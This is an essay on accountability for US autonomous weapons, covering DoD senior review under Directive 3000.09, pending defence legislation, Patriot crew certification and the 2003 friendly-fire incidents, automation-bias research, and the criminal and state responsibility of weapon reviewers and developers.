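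The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before. The paper recommends that the Pentagon treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive could then cover some of the recommendation software it now leaves out.

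### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the senior review into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft sets criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keeps records of the data and logic it uses to select targets. A repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

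These records could be very useful after a mistaken attack. If the loitering munition hit a lorry carrying pipes, investigators could see which images it had compared and what score it gave the lorry. Officials reviewing the next munition with similar software could then learn of the error from the repository. But neither record would show what the officials who approved the first munition had known about its weakness at dusk.

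The committee also wants commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This wording suggests that responsibility lies with the people who use the weapon rather than the officials who approved it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment means. The draft requires the weapon to have controls and monitoring data, but it is less specific about what the operator has to consider.

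The House of Representatives passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee's version directs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but Liang found it less specific and more deferential to the department. Congress does not appear to have passed a final law by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a budget summary from November, still refers to the defence bill by its Senate number. It is therefore unclear whether the final law will include the Senate's rules on records and incidents.

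### Fewer testers and a new command

The senior officials rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for much of what they know about how a weapon performs in realistic conditions. The Director can also require further tests after software changes. Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, on top of the 2025 cuts.

That figure is a request, and Congress decides the budget. But the Senate's draft would also make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. With a third of the money, the office would probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely. The armed services would still run their own tests, but the officials who approve weapons would have less independent advice on whether those tests were any good.

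Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also reorganising how the military buys and uses autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would "fuse procurement with operations" and have powers like those of an armed service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the command started. The team must discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

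The announcements don't explain how the command would fit into senior review. Under the 2023 directive, the heads of the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies must arrange legal reviews, certify operators and submit weapons for approval. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as approved. If the new command buys its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to give its commander the duties that come with buying them.

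Combining these duties could make responsibility easier to trace. A commander who had ordered the tests, read the results and then sent the munition into battle could hardly claim that somebody else understood it. But the same commander would want the munition to pass its tests, so an outside check would become more important. Nothing published about the command removes the three senior approvals, and the commander's signature should not replace them.

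### Should approval be faster?

Hegseth bases his argument for speed on Ukraine, which he thinks shows the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt. An approval that takes six months is of little use if the enemy changes tactics every few weeks. Delay can also get people killed, since a base without a working defence against drones stays exposed while officials finish the paperwork. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after officials write it.

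Two recent memos on counter-drone weapons apply this argument. The first, from 28 September, tells reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. It also makes a joint task force the central store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Reviewers can then reuse another service's work, which saves time without lowering the standard.

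The second memo, from 5 November, is more worrying. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. They would have to do so even if a reviewer refused a weapon because nobody had tested it near a civilian airport. This could make reviewers act promptly or make them reluctant to refuse. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The memo also drops an earlier line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel, although this doesn't necessarily mean the review itself has been dropped.

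In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued against a rushed policy, warning of friendly fire and of allies withdrawing bases or overflight rights after an accident. An enemy who knew this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. The argument is strong because even a government that cared only about military advantage, and not about enemy civilians, would want to know whether its munitions could mistake an ally's trucks for rocket launchers.

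Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and argues that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Its evidence is the department's refusal in February to accept the AI company Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive said then that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The dispute shows that the department resists limits set by a supplier, but not how carefully officials conduct senior reviews. The Pentagon also isn't publicly known to use frontier models inside autonomous weapons.

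Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He told NOTUS that it would still be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. His confidence is plausible for weapons that might fail in front of their own crews, but soldiers have less reason to notice when a munition hits the wrong lorry twenty kilometres away.

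Outsiders can't tell whether senior review causes much delay. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still saying little three years later. The delays that Hegseth's September memo singles out come from radio frequency approvals and safety reviews. The directive already exempts from senior review many of the weapons for which speed matters most, such as a supervised gun that defends a base against drones.

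The need for speed is therefore a reason to share data, hire more testers and let lawyers start early. It is a much weaker reason to drop senior review for a munition that searches an area where civilians live. For frequent software updates, the officials could approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. The directive seems to allow this, because it requires a new review only for changes the earlier approval did not cover.

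### What a signature commits an official to

Suppose the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approves the loitering munition after a half-hour briefing. The directive requires her to verify that testers assessed it in realistic conditions and that lawyers finished their review, but not to know that it confuses pipes with rocket launchers at dusk. She is still "in the position to understand" the weapon in the sense of the 2018 definition, because she can demand any report and has specialists to explain it. But she would have to ask about the weapon's failures to understand it herself.

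It is less clear that she would expect to answer for a later attack on a lorry. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, would cover her only in general terms, by making personnel responsible for development and deployment as well as use. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in 2026 that responsibility for lawful use rests "with the human operator and the chain of command". In American law, the operational chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders. It includes neither the under secretaries nor the vice chairman, so on the official's account none of the people who approved the munition is responsible for how soldiers use it.

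The White House memorandum doesn't fill this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability requires commanders and agency heads to answer for duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention an official who approves an unreliable weapon.

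Requiring three officials to approve a weapon may also make each feel less responsible. The directive gives all three the same list of findings and doesn't make one responsible for the tests and another for the training. The under secretary for policy might assume that the acquisition under secretary had studied the failure rate, when that official had relied on the testers. Years can also pass between approval of the design and approval of the finished munition, and the person who approved the design may have left by then.

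The signatures still make officials accountable, even if not culpable. An official who has approved a weapon can't later deny it, and Congress can ask what she had read. How well she could explain her decision depends on the record. The directive requires officials to document exemptions but doesn't prescribe a written statement of reasons for an approval, so the record might show only that three officials signed, and not what any of them understood.

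The American procedure does more to keep the record up to date than an ordinary weapon review, because it requires monitoring, further tests after changes and sometimes a new approval. But testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly, and each new version makes the original approval a less reliable description of what the troops have.

The directive also requires the armed services to certify that operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities, and to review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits. Combatant commanders must use the weapon in keeping with its testing and approval, but the directive doesn't require anyone to send them the test report or the terms of the approval.

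## Do operators and commanders learn what the reviewers and testers found?

If nobody has to send the test report to the troops, they have to learn about a weapon's failures from their training, manuals and orders. The Patriot air defence system is a good public example of how much of this information reaches them. The US Army has used it since 1984, and Army psychologists, Pentagon testers and an official task force have all published findings about its crews.

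Patriot uses a radar, a control station and several launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Only the control station has a crew, typically three operators (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Armies want this mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception.

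### How the US Army certifies a Patriot crew

New soldiers learn the basics at an Army school, then join a unit and work through twelve "gunnery tables", groups of tasks that get harder. *Missile Defense Certification*, a thesis by a naval officer (Biggs, 2008), describes the Army's rules. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how one battalion applied them. Details may have changed since, but the two accounts show what kind of knowledge the Army tested.

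| Stage | Deadline after joining the unit | What soldiers have to do | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Tables I–IV) | 90 days | Pass written and practical tests for one crew position | Refresher training |
| Intermediate (Tables V–VIII) | 180 days | Move and set up the equipment by day, then fight a simulated air battle as a crew | Every 180 days until the crew passes the advanced stage |
| Advanced (Tables IX–XII) | 270 days | Do much the same at night, against harder attacks | Every year |

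Crews practise on a simulator with replica consoles and the real software, and on training programs built into the equipment. The battle in the intermediate test lasts 45 to 60 minutes and includes hostile aircraft, ballistic missiles and equipment failures. Evaluators usually come from another battalion in the same brigade, if one is available. A unit loses its certification if a crew fails an evaluation or the unit has too few certified crews. An Army evaluator told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that passing Table VIII matters a great deal to commanders because it qualifies the unit to deploy.

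Instructors record each soldier's progress on one form and each crew's on another. The early tasks include setting up the radar, learning what every switch does and recognising the symbols on the screen. The forms show that a soldier can do these things, but they give little evidence of whether the soldier knows when the software is likely to be wrong.

Biggs also found that the Army had no equivalent of the Navy's computer system for keeping detailed certification results, and recommended that it keep such results for each unit. He points out that two certified units count as equally ready even if one has experienced specialists and the other has beginners. After a mistaken shot, investigators might therefore learn that the crew had passed certification, but not how it had handled a false alarm in the test.

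Hawley and Mares doubt that 270 days is long enough. They cite a rule of thumb that even entry-level expertise in complex work takes about 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time effort. Israel, which also uses Patriot, required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certified the officer who controls the weapon. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares accept that the Army may need earlier deadlines for its reports on unit readiness, but warn that commanders "must not equate certification and qualification".

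Operators may also be certified without having the skills the certificate is supposed to show. Some people in Patriot units told researchers that soldiers arrived from the Army school with Table IV certification, but the units' own trainers generally didn't think they met that standard. Hawley and Mares want commanders and training managers to check the quality of instructors, scenarios and marking, and to apply the standards consistently.

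### What the commander has to know

An operator's certificate contains answers to very few of the questions a commander faces. The table compares the six matters on Dan Saxon's list, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, with what a commander could learn from the certificate.

| What the commander must consider | What the crew's certificate shows | What else the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
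| Range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and the presence of civilians | The crew has learned the system's basic capabilities | Test results for both weapons, and current intelligence |
| Whether the weapon can comply with the law in this battlespace | Nothing | The conditions in the legal review, and tests in similar settings |
| Whether the mission needs closer human supervision | The crew has managed some set scenarios | Evidence of how often crews catch the machine's mistakes |
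| Whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once | The crew has practised with the controls | The time available in this kind of attack |
| Whether an enemy could tamper with the software | Nothing | The results of security tests |
| How well trained the operators are | They passed on a particular date | Their scores, their experience and the software version they trained on |

The certificate provides the closest thing to an answer to the last question, but a commander who has read Hawley and Mares would still want to know more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who rely more on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. A commander who receives a list of certified crews and a readiness chart marked green could easily feel that other people have dealt with the risks.

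During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officers' knowledge of Patriot's settings would have been more useful than any readiness chart. A Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado after the system misidentified it as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody had checked again.

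Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to be ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Three aircrew died in the two incidents.

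Hawley thinks the director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. The second look was a sensible precaution, but it depended on everyone understanding how two settings worked together. Commanders need to know this kind of fact, and they can't learn it from certification for somebody else's job.

The person who authorises a shot may not belong to the service that trained the crew. Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and in 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still had to approve any Patriot shot. The Army's gunnery tables test Patriot crews but not the Air Force officer who approves the shot.

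### Does training teach people when to trust the machine?

Good training should reduce both automation bias, where an operator relies on a machine's advice more than its performance justifies, and algorithm aversion, where an operator rejects the advice despite good evidence that it works.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults responded to advice about aircraft. About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries, which included China and Russia as well as the United States and several of its allies. Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive.

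Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. After they answered, most received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having completed "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

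People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much the participant already knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for participants at the bottom of an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent.

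This pattern should worry anyone who designs a short course, because a few weeks of instruction might make a cautious beginner comfortable with the software without teaching them enough to notice its mistakes. But the study doesn't prove that training has this effect, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and didn't assign anyone to a course. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing how a particular weapon fails.

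Because the advice was sometimes right, Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people who changed their answers switched in the right direction. Among those who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches were correct for people with the least AI background, and nearly 70 per cent for people with the most. Knowledge seems to help people choose which advice to follow. A certification exam should therefore test that skill, and not only count how often operators follow or overrule the machine.

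Describing the AI as extensively tested also raised switching, but by less than two percentage points on average. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly seemed to take more notice of the description, switching about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than a quarter of the time, largely regardless of the description. News of good test results may therefore be most useful to operators who can already do the job themselves, while others cannot tell from it whether the software is right in a particular case.

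The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the task was simple enough for the participants' answers to resemble those of the junior soldiers who would do it. That may be true of new soldiers, but Patriot crews have simulators, colleagues and orders, which could make them trust the machine more or less than a civilian at home would.

Evidence from military crews comes mostly from tests of whole systems rather than experiments like this one. When a unit trained on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares saw the soldiers finish the scheduled training without meeting the performance goals. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that some operators needed more expertise to use the same software than the Army's standard training provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests, particularly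 when events departed from the script. Certification based on familiar scenarios would not detect this weakness.

Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 Army study which found that training attack helicopter crews in coordination improved their performance about as much as keeping the same people together. They also describe more than ten years of Navy research after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy concluded that better displays can't make up for weak expertise, and that ships should train teams as well as individuals. Neither the Army study nor the Navy research measured trust in AI, but both support the Army's practice of certifying crews together, because a colleague may notice a false alarm that a tired operator accepts.

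### How a finding disappears on its way to the user

Suppose the testers' full report on the loitering munition describes the two mistaken attacks in 1,200 launches, both on lorries carrying pipes at dusk. A summary for senior officials gives the munition's accuracy as 99.8 per cent. Engineers turn the two errors into an operating limit, "reduced performance in low light", and the manual repeats it. The officers who write doctrine want a weapon that units can use at any hour, so they call it suitable for day and night. The rules of engagement then let operators attack "confirmed rocket launchers", which in practice means anything the software labels a rocket launcher on the operator's screen.

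Nobody has lied, but the operator has not heard about the pipes, the one detail that could have helped, so she doesn't know to look for them. "Reduced performance" suggests that the munition might miss a launcher at dusk, but the danger is that it will hit a lorry.

Something similar happened with Patriot's automatic mode. Early studies, which Hawley worked on, suggested that the software coped too badly with unusual or ambiguous situations to be used against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Then the mode seemed to work against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but he says he made no progress with the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 incidents, a specialist from the investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything.

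Hawley is describing his own warning, so a second source may be useful. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, but found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and used a largely automatic procedure suited to a heavy missile attack. There were only nine missile engagements in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

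A very low error rate can be misleading in these circumstances. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they did so three million times and the system misclassified one observation in a million as a missile. It would then raise three false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a quarter of all alarms would be false. The actual record was close to this, since two of the eleven Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. An instructor could truthfully have told the crews that the system almost never misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, and they would still have been wrong to trust every alarm.

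The board also found that the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies had performed very poorly. People had seen this in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In this case the armed forces already knew about the problem, but nobody had been persuaded to pay for a solution.

A lack of money also explains why a later warning about training had so little effect. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, from 2014, found that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. No money was available to fix this before the next big test, and the programme's managers accepted the risk to the test results. After that test ended in 2017, DOT&E said it had reached the same conclusion as it had for the three previous versions of the software. In 2018 DOT&E still described long-standing problems with training, but the test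 data supported the decision to field the new version. The Army may have improved the training since then, but DOT&E kept finding the problem for about a decade while crews continued to use the weapon.

### Secrets, updates and imported weapons

The public can read that Patriot's training was inadequate, but not what the crews failed to understand. DOT&E reported in 2013 that one new version performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others, but put the details in a classified report. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, an older field manual, also referred readers to a secret manual for the system's capabilities and the data they needed for planning.

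There is a good reason for this secrecy, because an enemy who knew which threats the software handled badly would use them. But it can also keep the information from friendly users. Secret programmes often restrict information to people who need it for their work, and somebody has to decide that a junior operator or a lawyer in the theatre is one of them. The operator needs to know which kinds of track deserve a second look, and she can learn that without the full report, in a classified classroom if necessary.

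The 2013 finding also shows why an update can make experience misleading. Suppose an operator has learned over three years of use that the old version handles a certain threat well. If the new version handles that threat worse, her confidence is dangerous, and an outdated manual will reinforce it. The Army had years between Patriot's major software versions to rewrite manuals and retrain crews, and the training still fell short. If a munition is updated overnight, operators may use the new version before their instructors hear about the change.

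Helmer and colleagues conclude that armies should repeat tests when the setting changes, if necessary in the theatre itself, and that they need a good way to communicate the results to the people who use a system or decide whether to use it. For the munition, each update could come with a single page listing what the new version does worse. Operators who hadn't read it could lose their certification until they had.

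The manufacturer may not want to supply that page. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe an "audit asymmetry", where users can see how a commercial model behaves only through the supplier's documents and a closed interface. They also warn of "version drift", where an update changes the kinds of mistakes a system makes. Their argument is conceptual, uses no data from armed forces, and mainly concerns AI that supports commanders, but the same problem could arise with recognition software in a weapon. If the company treats its training data as a trade secret, the army's instructors can't find out that it contained hardly any pictures of pipe lorries. They can still discover the mistake by testing the munition, but only if someone thinks to include pipes in the tests.

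Wei and Shu want governments to control when a new version comes into use and to be able to return to an old one. This would also help instructors, who could delay an update until they had taught operators about it. But delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault would leave crews using the faulty version, so an army would sometimes have to choose between a weapon its crews understand and one that works better.

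Foreign buyers are in a weaker position. CSIS counts 18 countries that operate Patriot, so most of its users didn't develop it. A buyer can ask for test reports as part of the sale, but the seller may refuse to release secret data, and the buyer may not be able to afford hundreds of launches of its own. Even if the seller shares a lot of data, it might come from tests for a different climate and a different enemy. A buyer can at least control how it trains its people. Israel's 31 months suggest that an importing country can take more care over training than the country that built the weapon.

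### Does certification help the operator or just provide someone to blame?

The best argument for certification is that it can teach operators things they would not learn from a manual. After 2003 the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews how to question the system's identification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that the system isn't always right. An operator who has practised questioning identifications has something useful to do when an alarm looks odd, and knows that her superiors expect her to do it.

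Certification can also make it easier for an operator to refuse an order. Suppose a captain wants to launch the loitering munition over farmland at dusk, but the operator learned on her course that it mistakes pipes for rocket launchers in bad light. She can cite a limit that her instructors taught her and tested her on. Without that training, she would have only a hunch to justify refusing an officer who probably assumes that the experts have approved the weapon. Evaluators have a similar power over units, because they can fail a crew that isn't ready for war.

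But a certificate also creates a record that can count against the operator. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, arguing that there was enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The same board had complained that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, which weakens the Army's case for blaming an operator who failed to depart from the routine.

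An even more serious problem is that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and training can only partly change this. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley now doubts that armies can reasonably expect reliable supervision of such systems at all. He also observes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even though somebody is at the controls.

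A general warning doesn't help much in that minute. Suppose every operator signs a statement that the software "may misidentify targets". The statement is true, and a lawyer could later use it to show that the operator knew the risk, but it doesn't help her decide which alarm to doubt. If she stops every shot, a real missile may kill the people she is defending, and if she stops none, she has ignored the warning. Her signature would make her appear to meet the tracing condition, although she never received the knowledge it requires.

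Whether certification is fair to operators therefore depends largely on what they have to do to pass. An exam in which the machine sometimes makes mistakes that testers have observed can show that an operator understands its weaknesses. She also needs to know that her commander will support her if she stops a launch and turns out to be wrong, and she needs enough time to act. If the munition's dive lasts four seconds, no course can teach her to examine the vehicle, remember the pipes and call off the attack before it hits.

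## Can developers and reviewers be held responsible for what they certified?

If an operator has only four seconds to call off a munition's dive, she hardly deserves the blame when it hits a lorry. The people who built and approved the munition are more likely to deserve it, because they knew or could have found out about the four-second limit and had months to consider it.

The munition's approval came with conditions, such as open country, clear weather and a working radio link. These conditions suggest that the people who built and approved the munition should answer for it if it fails within those limits, and that a commander who uses it outside them should answer for the failure instead. We already treat cranes this way. The maker answers if a crane rated for five tonnes collapses under four, and the site manager answers if somebody hangs eight tonnes from it.

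### Dividing responsibility by tested conditions

The division of responsibility is attractive because both sides can do their part. Reviewers can find out where the munition works, and commanders can use it only there. But the division needs several corrections to be fair.

A commander can respect a weapon's limits only if she has seen them. If testers warned that the weapon might hit lorries carrying pipes, but headquarters removed that detail when shortening the warning, whoever removed it is responsible if the weapon hits one. An inspector who misled a pilot would be responsible in the same way.

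Meeting every condition of a weapon's approval doesn't always excuse the commander. No reviewer could know that a column of refugees would cross the desert on a particular afternoon, but a commander who knows this and launches anyway is to blame.

A weapon's failure within its certified limits is not always somebody's fault. If a munition attacked the wrong vehicle twice in 1,200 test launches, the officials who approved it had reason to expect about one such attack in every 600 launches. When one happens, they have to explain why they thought the risk was worth taking. They deserve blame only if the risk was unreasonable or they could easily have reduced it, for example by forbidding launches at dusk.

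Finally, reviewers could write the limits to protect themselves. Suppose a reviewer approves the munition only where no civilians are within five kilometres, although the army plans to use it along a busy road. Almost every real launch would then break the conditions, and the commander would answer for almost every accident. Article 36 requires reviewers to consider a weapon's expected use, so a reviewer who knows the army's plan should either approve the munition for use on that road or reject it. If she approves it on conditions she knows nobody will keep, she should share responsibility for what happens there.

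### Roorda's argument

M. Roorda's defence of NATO targeting procedures relies on a similar division. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, no operator has to take part in the attack itself if commanders followed a proper procedure when they decided to use the weapon. Commanders who follow the procedure will launch the weapon only where it can behave as they intend. Those who launch it anywhere else have made a conscious and culpable decision, for which they are clearly responsible. Roorda concludes that there is no accountability gap in either case. Other writers, including Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

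Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and well in advance, and that a system of recognised duties helps make it fair to hold people responsible. But they think Roorda is wrong to assume that existing practices are enough, because following a procedure doesn't by itself give a commander the understanding that tracing requires.

Roorda's argument has another weakness, which concerns the reviewers. If a commander follows every step of the procedure and launches in conditions that the approval covers, but the munition hits a lorry, she has made no culpable decision. She relied on other people's assurance that the munition would behave as she intended, so the argument works only if one of them can be held responsible for that assurance.

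### Can a reviewer satisfy the tracing condition?

The 2018 definition refers to a person involved in "designing, programming, operating and deploying" the system. A reviewer, who reads a file and writes an opinion, does none of these things in the ordinary sense.

It would be too literal to exclude the reviewer for that reason, because she helps decide where the army may deploy the munition when she sets conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give the inspectors and engineers behind a pilot a "second-order responsibility" for the pilot's ability to meet his own. The reviewer similarly has a duty to give the commander what is needed to carry out the commander's duty not to attack civilians.

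The reviewer must also know that she answers for the weapon. The definition ties other people's moral reactions to a person's role, so it is enough for her to realise that people could justifiably blame her for approving launches at dusk even though she had read about the two lorries. She need not expect the blame that would fall on someone who had aimed at the lorry.

A reviewer can therefore satisfy the tracing condition, but only for harm that a better review would have prevented, which excludes an attack that was wrong because of something only the commander knew. Her responsibility also depends on her authority, so if she advised against the munition and a minister bought it anyway, the minister is responsible for that decision.

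### Criminal liability

Very little of this moral responsibility carries over into criminal law. A person commits a war crime only by acting "willfully". *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) takes this to mean that a prosecutor must prove intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to cause serious violations without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and thinks that nobody should be convicted in those cases.

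The International Criminal Court sets an even higher standard. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires both intent and knowledge. In the Katanga case, the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk. On this reading of the treaty, a reviewer who reads about the pipe lorries and accepts the risk by approving the munition for use at dusk has not committed a war crime, even though this is probably the worst conduct one can realistically expect from a reviewer.

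Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat criminal liability for recklessness as unsettled in international law generally. They are clearer that someone who develops an autonomous weapon intending it to attack civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, could be criminally responsible. But there is no agreed international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and failing to take precautions, the closest description of what a careless reviewer does, isn't an international crime.

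Timing causes another problem for prosecutors. A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, but a programmer may have finished the recognition software in peacetime, five years before anyone fired the munition. A court could date the crime to the munition's attack and treat the programmer's work as an earlier contribution, but it would still need proof of what the programmer knew or intended at the time. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* adds that opaque software makes even negligence hard to prove.

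This problem is smaller for people who keep working on the munition during the war. If an engineer releases a new version every week after seeing reports that the last one hit lorries, they know what the software does and are contributing to a conflict already under way. The same is true of an official who approves the new version overnight.

Aiding and abetting is the most natural charge against someone who supplied a weapon but didn't fire it. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted the owner of a firm and his deputy for supplying Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. The court acquitted one of the firm's technicians, after hearing no evidence that he could have influenced the supply. The case shows that suppliers can be guilty of war crimes, but the convictions depended on their knowledge of a deliberate crime. If the commander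 honestly believed that the munition would attack only launchers, she has committed no crime, so the reviewer hasn't assisted one. The Rome Statute is again stricter, because it requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

*The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) examines joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine covering people who share a criminal plan. The doctrine could apply to engineers who build a weapon for a government that they know intends to massacre civilians. It is of little use against engineers who wanted the munition to hit launchers but did their work badly.

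Command responsibility seems more promising at first, because it can cover carelessness. It makes a military superior liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers and procurement officers could count as commanders, alongside operators and military officers. They also want accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. They prefer these changes to strict liability and think judges could make them without new treaties. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which only recommend targets.

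It is hard to see a reviewer as a commander. A colonel can order soldiers to stop shooting, but a reviewer usually has no control over a munition once she has approved it. A munition also has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime that she should have prevented. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Guido Acquaviva's 2023 observation that the Rome Statute's rule on superiors is about human beings and is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. Command responsibility would fit better if an official who could suspend the munition's approval kept receiving reports of mistaken attacks and did nothing.

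Their proposal on accessory liability makes more sense for reviewers because it depends on what a person knew, which a signed summary of the test results could prove. But the proposal would considerably extend current law, and a reviewer charged under it could fairly object that nobody had told her the rule when she signed.

Tim McFarland's chapter *Accountability*, from his 2020 book, rejects the suggestion that autonomy creates a gap in legal accountability. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, accepts that a gap already exists when people do the fighting, but argues that we should not treat it as inevitable. A soldier who honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher commits no war crime, but the mistake is usually one person's isolated error. A reviewer who approves faulty recognition software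 allows the same mistake in every unit that receives it, which is a good reason to want somebody held responsible for the approval.

### When the state is responsible

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. According to Bo and colleagues, a state is responsible if it has breached an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. Weapon reviewers are usually officials, so their conduct is easy to attribute to the state. Fault or damage is necessary only if the particular obligation requires it.

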